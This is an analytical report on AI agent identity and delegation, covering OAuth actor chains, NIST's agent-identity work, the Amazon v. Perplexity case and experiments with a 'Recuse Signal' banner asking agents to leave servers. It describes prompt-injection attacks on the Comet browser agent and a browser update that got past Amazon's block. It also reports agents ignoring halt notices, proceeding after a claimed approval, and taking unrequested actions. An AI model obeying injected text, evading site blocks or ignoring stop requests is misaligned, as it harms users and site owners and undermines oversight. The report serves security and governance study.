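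Whole-chain intersection can also block legitimate work. Suppose Carol asks summarizer-tech to coordinate a report, and it asks summarizer-hr for a summary of the HR guidelines. Carol and summarizer-hr are allowed to read the guidelines, but summarizer-tech isn't, so the request fails. The company might respond by giving every coordinating agent access to HR material, which would weaken least privilege. The request should fail if the summary goes back through summarizer-tech, because that agent would see HR material it isn't allowed to read. But if summarizer-hr sends the summary straight to Carol, the refusal is unnecessary because summarizer-tech never sees it.

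Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, suggest that Red Hat isn't alone in having to improvise. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, write that the token exchange standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate a chain of actors over successive exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient sees. Showing recipients only part of the chain would help with a conflict South describes, in which the identifiers that make agents accountable also let services track the people behind them from site to site.

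Trust is also a problem when a chain of actors crosses company boundaries. In *OAuth Actor Receipts*, McGuinness points out that a service normally relies on the latest token issuer to have preserved the chain accurately. A careless or dishonest issuer could leave out an agent, and the token's signature would still be valid. The proposed receipts would give the service separately signed evidence of the earlier steps.

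### A delegation signed by the person

In an ordinary token exchange, the file server relies on the authorization server's statement that the assistant is acting for Dana. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that Dana sign the delegation herself. Their design uses three tokens:

- A user ID token, which an identity provider issues when Dana logs in.
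- An agent ID token, which identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which Dana signs. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the assistant may do and when its authority ends.

A service can check Dana's signature and confirm that all three tokens belong together. This is stronger evidence of delegation than an authorization server's assertion, provided only Dana can use the signing key. If the key is on her laptop and the assistant runs under her account, the assistant might be able to sign its own delegation.

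The agent ID token can also describe an agent's limitations, which permissions don't cover. South and colleagues describe a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the available information. If the agent had presented a token that described this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video. This would work only if the description were accurate and the portal read it.

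People usually state limits in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too ambiguous to enforce directly. They suggest that a language model translate these limits into formal rules about resources, which the user then reviews. For example, if a user allowed access to a project's directories but excluded its financial folders, the model would list those directories and folders. Conventional software would enforce the list, so a later prompt injection couldn't change it.

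This is sensible for files and databases, although South and colleagues leave testing the translations to future work. The review may be the weak point, because it can cause the same consent fatigue as approval prompts, and a page of access rules is harder to read than a prompt. As with Ibrahim and Li's scopes, a rule that gave the assistant full control of the payroll folder would have permitted the deletion at 14:02.

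### NIST's agent identity project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project, and its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces that it has released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. The centre now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

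NIST's August post, which also draws on the comments, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common, and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. For companies, it considers existing standards such as OAuth a good starting point. It is less confident about consumers, whose agents a company doesn't control, and says people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easier one.

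In October 2026 NIST set out ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As Biometric Update summarizes them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. This logging requirement is stricter than the AWS method described by Steele, which relies on the agent's cooperation.

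NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so the list describes goals the project has yet to demonstrate. The concept paper focused on companies, but the planned demonstrations also cover consumer settings. The final product will be a practice guide.

### What a correct token can't establish

Suppose the token has a valid signature, identifies Dana and the exact instance of her assistant, and includes deletion in its scope. The investigator then knows which agent deleted the March file and under whose authority, but not whether Dana intended the deletion. She may have asked the assistant to delete the file, or only to free up some space.

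To answer that question, the investigator needs a record of Dana's instruction. South describes a protocol that creates such records for purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. It records the user's general instruction in a signed Intent Mandate and approval of a particular purchase in a signed Cart Mandate. If Dana had signed a similar approval for this deletion, she would find it hard to deny authorizing it. But the protocol also lets an agent generate the Cart Mandate itself when a purchase meets conditions the user set in advance. An equivalent for files might contain only Dana's signed request to free up space, and someone would still have to judge whether that request covered deleting the March file.

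The token also cannot show whether injected text caused the deletion. A document in the payroll folder might have contained an instruction to delete the March file, but the token would have the same subject, actor and scope either way. A record of everything the assistant read before 14:02 would reveal any planted instruction, but not whether the assistant would have deleted the file without it. The company could test this by repeating the task on copies of the folder. If the assistant deleted the file in 18 of 20 runs with the document and in none of 20 without it, the document would be the likely cause.

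Log entries with no actor claim are the hardest to interpret. Suppose 60 entries name only Dana, but she performed 20 of the actions and a coding agent running under her account performed the other 40. If the company assumes that an entry without an actor claim records a human action, it will be wrong about 40 of them. This mistake is more tempting when other entries correctly identify agents, because investigators get used to seeing agents identified.

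An agent that has been using delegation correctly can also end up with a person's login. NIST warns that agents can request a password through elicitation, a feature for asking the user for more information during a task. If Dana enters hers, the agent can log in as her, and any tokens the server then issues will name only Dana.

Better tokens won't fix this, because the agent is using a credential that the company issued for Dana's own use. The company has to keep such credentials where the agent can't use them. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which would help if the container held none of Dana's keys or open sessions. The company could also require her to touch a hardware key for each login. An outside website can't control how its customers run their agents, so a request with a customer's valid session and no actor claim could come from the customer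 or an agent.

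## An agent in a customer's account: Amazon v. Perplexity

An online shop can't decide how its customers' agents log in, as a company can for its own staff's agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Perplexity argued that the customer's permission was enough. In August 2026 a US appeals court sided with Perplexity without settling the question of permission.

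### From Perplexity's accounts to the customer's own

Amazon gives the fullest account of how the dispute began in a letter from its lawyer, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). According to the letter, in November 2024 a Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro was placing orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning their purchases. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

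Comet uses the customer's account. Amazon noticed the agent in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself, but Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Its letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued the next day.

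The two companies don't seem to disagree about whether Comet identified itself. In a blog post that Sneos (2025) reposted, Perplexity presents the lack of identification as a principle, which makes impersonation a design goal: "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." Perplexity says the assistant visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and can't do anything the user can't.

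Comet was harder for Amazon to control than Buy with Pro. To stop Buy with Pro, Amazon could have closed the accounts Perplexity managed without shutting out any customers. With Comet, the customer is the only principal Amazon's servers can identify.

### What Amazon's servers received

Suppose Dana asks Comet to reorder printer paper. The law firm WSGR, drawing on the appeals court's opinion, describes how the parts communicate:

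1. The browser on Dana's laptop fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click a button.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends Amazon the resulting request.

Amazon's servers take part only in the first and last steps. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent in a browser can use its user's cookies without seeing them, because the browser attaches them to each request. Perplexity says that customers' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers, according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*. That is safer for Dana than handing over her password. It also means the request for printer paper comes from her own laptop, with her session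 cookie.

| What Amazon receives | Dana clicks in Chrome | The assistant clicks in Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Dana's | Dana's |
| Source of the request | Dana's laptop | Dana's laptop |
| User-agent string | Chrome | Chrome |
| Timing and pattern of clicks | A person's | Possibly different |

The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Comet's string matched Chrome's, and Amazon alleges in its complaint that the agent therefore "covertly poses as a human customer". Educated Guesswork offers a more innocent explanation. Websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognize, so the makers of new browsers copy the strings of established ones. Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari for this reason. Comet also uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome.

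This explains why a new browser would call itself Chrome, but not why Perplexity would release a new version the day after Amazon blocked the old one, as Amazon says it did.

A truthful string would also have given Amazon less information than it wanted. Dana can click on things herself in Comet, so the word "Comet" would identify the browser but not whether she or the assistant was using it. To show that, the string would have to change whenever the assistant took over, and even then any program could copy it.

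Amazon's statements about whether it could recognize the agent seem to conflict. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's, but Kaba's letter says that Amazon identified that activity, traced it and blocked it. Both could be true at different times if Amazon found a distinguishing feature of one version and the update removed it. The letter doesn't identify any such feature. If Amazon relied on clues such as timing, its method was of the kind Munirathinam calls heuristic and defeatable, and it may have worked for about a day.

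### Whose permission counts

Perplexity and Amazon are proposing different rules for the same session:

Perplexity: agent's permissions = customer's permissions

Amazon: agent's permissions = customer's permissions ∩ permissions Amazon gives to agents

Dana can look at products, read her order history and pay with a stored card. Cooley reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site. Comet can do all three things under Perplexity's rule, but can only look at products under Amazon's. Amazon's rule is a form of permission intersection, but Amazon's servers can't apply it if they receive only Dana's name.

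Both companies can use role-based access control to support their arguments. Dana has the role of customer, and Amazon, as administrator, decides what that role includes and who gets it. The basic model doesn't let Dana assign her role to someone else, which favours Amazon. Perplexity can answer that she hasn't assigned it to anyone. She opened a session, and under the model a session has its user's permissions no matter what software runs in it.

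In a relationship graph, the disagreement is over whether Dana may create a single tuple, "Dana has delegated to Comet", and whether the engine should count it. Ibrahim and Li let any person who holds a permission start a chain of delegation, but the company that runs the engine chooses whether to adopt that rule, and Amazon has not.

The answer might reasonably differ by object. Dana's order history is a record of her own purchases, so she has a strong claim to choose who reads it for her. Amazon runs the checkout and bears the risk if an order is fraudulent, so it has a better claim to set conditions there. An Amazon account includes both, and neither company's rule distinguishes between them.

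Amazon's main argument for setting conditions is security. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could use prompt injection to steal data through Comet. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a competing browser maker. A user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page containing planted instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Attackers could also hide instructions in Amazon's own product photos. A browser maker would struggle to filter these out because the agent has to read the page to shop.

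Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit. An attacker who controlled the agent could buy things in Dana's name, but so could one who exploited an ordinary browser flaw, and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over those. The comparison is fair about the damage but leaves out attribution. If Dana disputes an order, Amazon's records show only that she placed it. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have asked her to confirm an unusual purchase, or at least looked for planted text afterwards. This is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but not to keep them out.

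### Barriers, terms and letters

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. The CFAA carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. According to WSGR, Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorization, or beyond its authorization, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages.

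A website can refuse access in several ways, and US courts don't treat them alike.

| How the site refuses | Likely treatment under the CFAA | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A technical barrier around part of a system | Getting past it can count as unauthorized access | *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) |
| Terms of use | A breach is mainly a matter of contract | *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) |
| A written notice to a particular company, backed by blocks | Carrying on can count as unauthorized access, even with users' consent | *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) |

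Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the Supreme Court's holding in *Van Buren* that someone exceeds authorized access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. If Dana is allowed to open the payroll folder, she doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by reading a colleague's salary out of curiosity, though she may be fired for it. She might violate the Act if she opened a folder she isn't allowed to access.

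The Supreme Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, interprets the gates as technical barriers, not written policies. That reading is common, but the Court expressly left open whether contracts or policies could also count as gates.

Terms of use can matter a great deal even when the CFAA does not apply, as in the *hiQ* litigation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that copying public LinkedIn pages was not access "without authorization". But Ropes & Gray note that a lower court then found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

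*Power Ventures* was the closest precedent to Amazon's case. Power ran a service that used Facebook users' logins with their consent. Facebook blocked the service and told Power by letter to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable, writing that "once permission has been revoked, technological gamesmanship" is no excuse. Kaba quoted this passage to Perplexity. By then Amazon had blocked Perplexity, warned it directly and sent a formal letter, much as Facebook had done with Power, so Perplexity could hardly claim that it had misunderstood.

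### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to stop the disputed conduct while the case continues. She relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had previously applied to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She accepted that customers had given Comet permission but found that their permission did not necessarily amount to authorization from Amazon, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*.

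Just before the injunction was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Chesney had concentrated on authorization, but the panel first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, taking access to mean gaining entry. It concluded that the user had, with the assistant's help. Perplexity had not accessed them itself, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It had not accessed them through the assistant either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the panel held that the assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it may be.

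The panel added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity get in. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power had directly caused messages to appear on Facebook, and because the earlier court had assumed access without analysing it at length. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

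If Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, it didn't need authorization, so the panel never had to decide whether a customer can grant access that the site has withdrawn. The panel limited its holding to access under these laws, on the facts before it, and wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it says the panel adopted civil liberties groups' argument that platforms shouldn't be free to deny users' delegation at will.

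The panel's test also depends on where the software runs. Suppose Perplexity moved Dana's browser session to its own computers, as some agent services do. The same model could choose the same click and send the same cookie, and Amazon would have the same reasons to object. But Perplexity's servers would be contacting Amazon's directly, and Ropes & Gray thinks a court might reach a different result. WSGR advises companies that operate agents to avoid such direct connections.

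The test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of who controls the agent. Dana asked for printer paper, and Perplexity's servers chose each step. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that backed Amazon, argued that the panel gave too little weight to the evidence of Perplexity's control. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association's complaint of "profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for the agent's actions.

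Dana could face consequences too. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could bring computer-access or other claims against them. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers. It could close Dana's account, but that would lock her out along with the agent.

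Perplexity could still be liable on other grounds. WSGR lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property), interference with contracts, and the law against circumventing digital locks. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster defeated RMG, whose software helped brokers buy event tickets quickly, on several legal theories, even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers, not RMG, operated the software.

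Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. As of late November 2026, the case was back in the district court, and no court had issued a final judgment. Everything-PR says Amazon has amended its complaint, so the next ruling may concern different claims.

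### Signing requests

Perplexity could have Comet identify itself more reliably by signing its requests than by sending a user-agent string. Srinivasan describes Web Bot Auth, in which the operator of an automated client signs its requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key in a registry. To check that a request comes from a particular operator's agent, a website looks up the operator's public key and verifies the signature. Another program can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Srinivasan reports that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard have implemented such signatures for agent traffic.

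Amazon would receive Perplexity's signature alongside Dana's session cookie, so it would know both whose account it was and whose agent was acting. It could then apply permission intersection, much as a service can when a token carries an actor claim. But the signature would identify only the operator, not which copy of Comet sent the request.

Comet's requests are harder to sign than those of a crawler in a data centre because they leave from customers' laptops. If Perplexity put one private key in every copy of the browser, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity could instead give each installation its own key, or sign requests on its servers and send the signatures back to the laptop. The second method would involve Perplexity more closely in each request to Amazon, which it might want to avoid after a ruling that depended on how little contact its servers had with Amazon's.

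Srinivasan also describes systems in which a digital wallet signs for the user, and she sees the signature as proof of who authorized the agent. As with a signed delegation token, the signature proves this only if the agent can't use the signing key.

She argues that signatures would also make the law easier to apply. If a site requires a signature for certain pages, an agent has to present a valid one, forge one or go around the check, and a court can tell which it did. That works for an interface that only agents use, but Dana and Comet use the same checkout page, and Amazon can't require an agent's signature there without shutting out its human customers. A cooperative agent can sign to prove what it is, but one that doesn't sign still looks like a person. Since August, a site in the Ninth Circuit that catches an agent going around the check must also show that the agent's maker, not the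 user, accessed its computers.

### The objection that sites will block their rivals

Perplexity opposes identification because it says Amazon would use it to shut out competitors. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from sellers who pay for prominent places in search results. An agent can skip those results. Perplexity's agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", the company said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Kaba's letter partly supports this suspicion, because Kaba complains in it about Comet's effect on the shopping experience as well as about security. For example, Kaba objects that Comet doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Dana may be willing to give up that option to avoid the advertisements.

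The history of the user-agent string also supports the objection. Browser makers began copying each other's strings because websites used accurate strings to discriminate against some browsers. An agent that identified itself truthfully would probably face similar treatment. Amazon's terms go further and bar agents from customers' accounts even when they identify themselves.

Srinivasan accepts that a few identity providers could form a cartel, and that platforms could use identity checks to exclude rivals. She recommends simpler registration for small developers and scrutiny by competition authorities. She also replies that anonymity has drawbacks for everyone, because a site that can't distinguish well-behaved agents from malicious ones is likely to add more logins and paywalls that human visitors would also face.

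Perplexity also defends indistinguishable agents on privacy grounds, but that argument is less persuasive here. Amazon already knows who Dana is because she has logged in. A signature would reveal which software she was using. The argument is stronger for a site she visits without an account, where a signature could help someone track her.

Requiring an agent to identify itself and excluding it are separate decisions, even though Amazon's terms combine them. A law or an agreement between the companies could require agents to identify themselves when they make a purchase. It could also let a shop ask the customer for confirmation, but forbid it to refuse an outside agent for doing what its own assistant may do. Perplexity would then have much less reason to hide Comet. Without such a rule, identifying Comet would make Amazon's log more accurate, but Perplexity's users would lose a working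 assistant.

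## A server that asks agents to leave: the Recuse Signal experiments

Amazon could write to Perplexity because it knew which company made Comet. When Marek's agent logs in to an ordinary server, the owner sees only Marek and often has nobody to write to. Munirathinam's login banner sends the request to leave to the agent over the connection. The banner is one form of the broader Recuse Signal design (2026), and Munirathinam measured how often agents complied.

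### One line and four directives

The signal's fixed-format line contains the marker `RECUSE/` and one of four directives.

| Directive | When the server sends it | What a cooperative agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | At login | Leave without running a command, and report the notice to its operator |
| `throttle` | At login | Carry on, but more slowly |
| `warn` | At login | Carry on, and acknowledge the notice |
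| `halt` | During a task | Stop, even if the task is unfinished |

Over SSH, the server sends the line in its login banner, which takes the owner almost no effort to set up. Datadog's *Enable SSH Warning Banner* explains that an administrator turns the banner on with one line in the server's configuration, which names a file containing the text.

The PostgreSQL database sends the line as a NOTICE, an informational message separate from the rows a query returns. A program that collects only the rows may not pass the notice to the model. Munirathinam checked that the PostgreSQL version and a third version, for the container platform Kubernetes, deliver the signal, but used only the SSH version to test whether agents would withdraw.

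In every form, the notice is only a request, and an agent with working credentials can ignore it. But it contains information that the permission check lacks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explains that a service's authorization rules determine what a credential may do, but not what a particular agent should do for a particular task.

### What five models did at login

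Munirathinam gave agents a harmless job, checking a server's disk space over SSH. The account had no special privileges, and the tool that ran the agents' commands accepted only a short list of read-only ones. The instructions never told the agents to ignore warnings. Five models did the job under four conditions (`deny`, `throttle`, `warn` and no notice at all), with 20 trials per model in each condition, or 400 in total. The testing software inserted the notice into the banner text and changed only the directive between conditions.

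Without a notice, the agents completed the job in 98 of 100 trials, so they were not generally reluctant to log in. With a `deny` notice, four of the models often left without running a command. The intervals below were calculated from the counts with the exact method that Munirathinam applies to other results.

| Model | Withdrew on `deny` | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83% to 100% |
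| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83% to 100% |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 (75%) | 51% to 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 (55%) | 32% to 77% |

The four models together withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, or 82.5%. That rate reflects the mix of models more than the behavior of agents in general. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would have been 55 of 60, or 92%. The intervals for GPT-4o and Gemini overlap too much to rank them, but Gemini clearly differed from the two models that withdrew every time.

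Every agent that didn't withdraw tried to run at least one command. The tool blocked many of GPT-4o's commands because they weren't on the permitted list, so the figures measure what the agents tried to do, whether or not they succeeded.

The fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the notice in only 3 of its 20 `deny` trials and withdrew in none of those. In the other 17 it produced garbled output and never connected. Munirathinam attributes this to trouble with the task and its format, and leaves Llama out of the average. But the 98 completed control trials mean that Llama finished at least 18 of its 20 trials without the notice, so something about the notice seems to have caused the failures. Llama stayed off the server in those 17 `deny` trials, but not because it had understood the request.

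The banner would considerably reduce the number of agents on a server, but nothing enforces its request, and it would almost never keep all of them out. An owner who wants no agents on the server needs every one to comply. If agents like GPT-4o, with a 75% chance of withdrawing each time, made ten independent login attempts, the chance that they would withdraw all ten times would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. At Gemini's rate, it would be about 0.3%.

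### Slowing down and passing on a warning

No agent withdrew in the 176 `throttle` and `warn` trials in which it registered the notice. A notice would also fail if agents treated every `RECUSE/` line as a ban, because they would abandon their tasks when the owner had only asked them to slow down. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left every time they saw `deny` and continued every time they saw `throttle` or `warn`, although the rest of the banner was identical.

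However, they carried on as they would have without a notice. Under `throttle`, no agent mentioned pacing itself, and the number of commands barely differed from the control trials. An automatic count had first labelled some of these agents as having limited themselves, but Munirathinam found that it used the wrong baseline and discarded the label. These results tell us little about `throttle`, because the job was too short. Gemini needed only one command in 19 of 20 trials with the notice and in 19 of 20 without it, so in those trials it had nothing to slow down. A fair test would need a job with hundreds of requests, such as working through a large database table.

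In an older version of the same request, a busy web server returns an error with a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds the client should wait before trying again. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested how the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI respond to a ten-second delay. None of them waited and then tried again. After one kind of error, OpenAI's fetcher retried too soon. Anthropic's gave up, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. These fetchers are ordinary programs that retrieve pages for a model, so the result reflects how the vendors built them, not a model's willingness to cooperate. It suggests that `throttle` would be better handled by software around the agent, which could read the directive and add the delay itself. A server can also limit the rate of requests without anyone's cooperation, but the limit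 would then apply to Marek too.

The `warn` results are worse for the design, since `warn` requires almost nothing of an agent. In 100 trials, no agent passed the warning on to its operator, so an owner using `warn` to tell people that their agents are on a sensitive machine would have reached none of them. The agent registered the warning in 88 of the trials, and Llama failed to register it in the other 12.

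The wording may be part of the reason. Only the directive changed between conditions, so the agents probably had to infer from the word "warn" that they should report anything. Where a rule reaches the agent also seems to matter. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested agents on open-source projects, some of which require contributors to disclose that they used AI. When they quoted that rule in an instruction file that the agent loads at the start, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each disclosed truthfully in 23 of 30 runs. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were less reliable and sometimes named the wrong vendor, signing their work as Claude, so an owner who wants to know which agent visited shouldn't rely on the agent's own account.

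### When the prompt says the owner has approved

Munirathinam also tried telling the agents that the server's owner had explicitly authorized the check. In this smaller test, the server itself sent the `deny` banner. GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials without the added sentence but proceeded in four of five with it. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew, as did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had only two trials.

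The change in GPT-4o is probably real, even though there were only five trials. If the sentence had no effect and GPT-4o proceeded a quarter of the time, as it did in the larger test, the chance of it proceeding in four or more of five trials would be less than 2%. Other evidence suggests that agents respond strongly to a sentence about what they are allowed to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents take actions nobody asked for during ordinary tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this work, Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorized scope and in 17.1% when it did not. An agent that obeys a written limit may therefore be matching the words, and may be much worse at recognizing an unwritten limit.

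Claude Code explained that it gave the banner priority over the approval claimed in its prompt because the server was "the authoritative source at the point of access." Munirathinam considers this desirable. Someone trying to turn the agent into a confused deputy could write a false claim of approval into a prompt, and an agent that gives weight to the server's own notice is harder to trick into entering.

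The banner is also just text, and Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send a Recuse Signal to manipulate an agent. Defences against prompt injection therefore tend to give such text low priority. A sample defensive prompt in *SafeClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of tool-using agents, puts the user's goal above documents and anything that tools return. An agent that followed this prompt would have reason to discount the banner, which arrives as tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting instructions, makes an exception for tool output that has been given authority by a higher-priority policy, as when an operator tells an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, but not for a document that merely claims authority.

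On that view GPT-4o behaved correctly, because its user had reported an approval and nobody had told it to obey banners. The approval was also real, since Munirathinam both owned the server and wrote the prompt. The agents that withdrew therefore turned down a job they were allowed to do.

But they couldn't have known that, and a good rule for agents also has to work when the approval is false. If Marek's agent wrongly withdraws, Marek loses a few minutes reading its report and confirming that the owner approved the work. If it wrongly enters a production database and starts changing records, it may do serious damage within minutes. Withdrawing and asking is the better default for a `deny` because a `deny` only reduces what the agent does. Whether servers outrank users matters little here. The agent shouldn't give the same deference to a banner with instructions to upload a file, since following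 them would add to what it does.

But staying out can do more harm than going in, for example when an intruder has taken over a server and posts a `deny` to keep a security agent from investigating. The company that runs the agent can prepare for this better than the model can. It could tell its agents to obey `deny` notices on production servers except during a declared incident, which would give the notices the delegated authority that *IH-Benchmark* requires and make the exception explicit. The agents would still need a way to check that someone had declared an incident, because a sentence in the prompt saying so would bring back the original problem.

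### Stopping an agent that has already started

Munirathinam expected `halt` to be harder than `deny`, since an agent partway through a job has a reason to finish it. The test used a four-step server health check, and the notice appeared after the second command. Two OpenAI models stopped in 0 of 40 trials. In 20 trials the notice was in a command's output, and the agents never acknowledged it. They seem to have read the output for the disk and memory figures and skipped the rest. In the other 20 the notice came through the prompt. The agents acknowledged it every time, but still ran the remaining commands before mentioning it in their summaries.

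An agent that finishes two harmless commands and then reports the notice is mildly disobedient, but the same habit is more dangerous when the remaining step can't be undone. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this habit in newer models. They describe an agent that cancels a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped midway in 16 of 20 trials on the same server. This complicates the explanation that agents commit to a task once they have begun it. That explanation fits GPT-4o-mini, which withdrew every time at login and never stopped midway. Gemini was, if anything, more likely to stop midway than to withdraw at login. An owner can't infer from a model's behaviour at login how it will behave later.

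To make agents stop reliably, Munirathinam moved the decision out of the model. In an agent's loop, the model chooses a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. Munirathinam added an interceptor that searches every result for the `halt` marker and, if it finds one, ends the loop before the model can choose another command. The interceptor ended the run in all 120 trials, which covered six models. Munirathinam calls this result deterministic by construction, so it confirms that the code works but is not evidence of how the models behave. Without the interceptor, the same six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials of the same simulated task. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100.

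The interceptor belongs to whoever runs the agent. Marek's company can install it for its own agents, but the owner of an outside server can't make the company do so. The owner can end the session, revoke the key or cut the network connection without the company's help, but revoking the key also locks Marek out.

When an interceptor obeys a marker, an attacker could stop agents by putting the marker in text they will read, such as a log file or a support ticket. Munirathinam found no false stops in 60 control trials, but those trials used harmless output and no attacker. A check that doesn't depend on text avoids this problem. *If Agents Were Angels* describes one that sits between the agent's tools and the service. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and a separate policy for each agent can only tighten that limit. Under the design's assumptions, the agent can't choose its policy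 or bypass the check. Such a check could refuse every command to a production server from the start, so nobody would have to send a `halt`.

### How far the login results carry

All of these figures come from a preprint by one author, Munirathinam, who designed the signal, wrote the scoring rules and ran the trials on their own infrastructure. Software did the scoring, and a person checked 30 transcripts from the login experiment. Munirathinam released the code and logs and reported several results that count against the design, including the failures of `throttle`, `warn` and `halt`, which makes the favourable result somewhat more credible. The login experiment used essentially one wording of the notice, and a shorter or more polite one might do better or worse.

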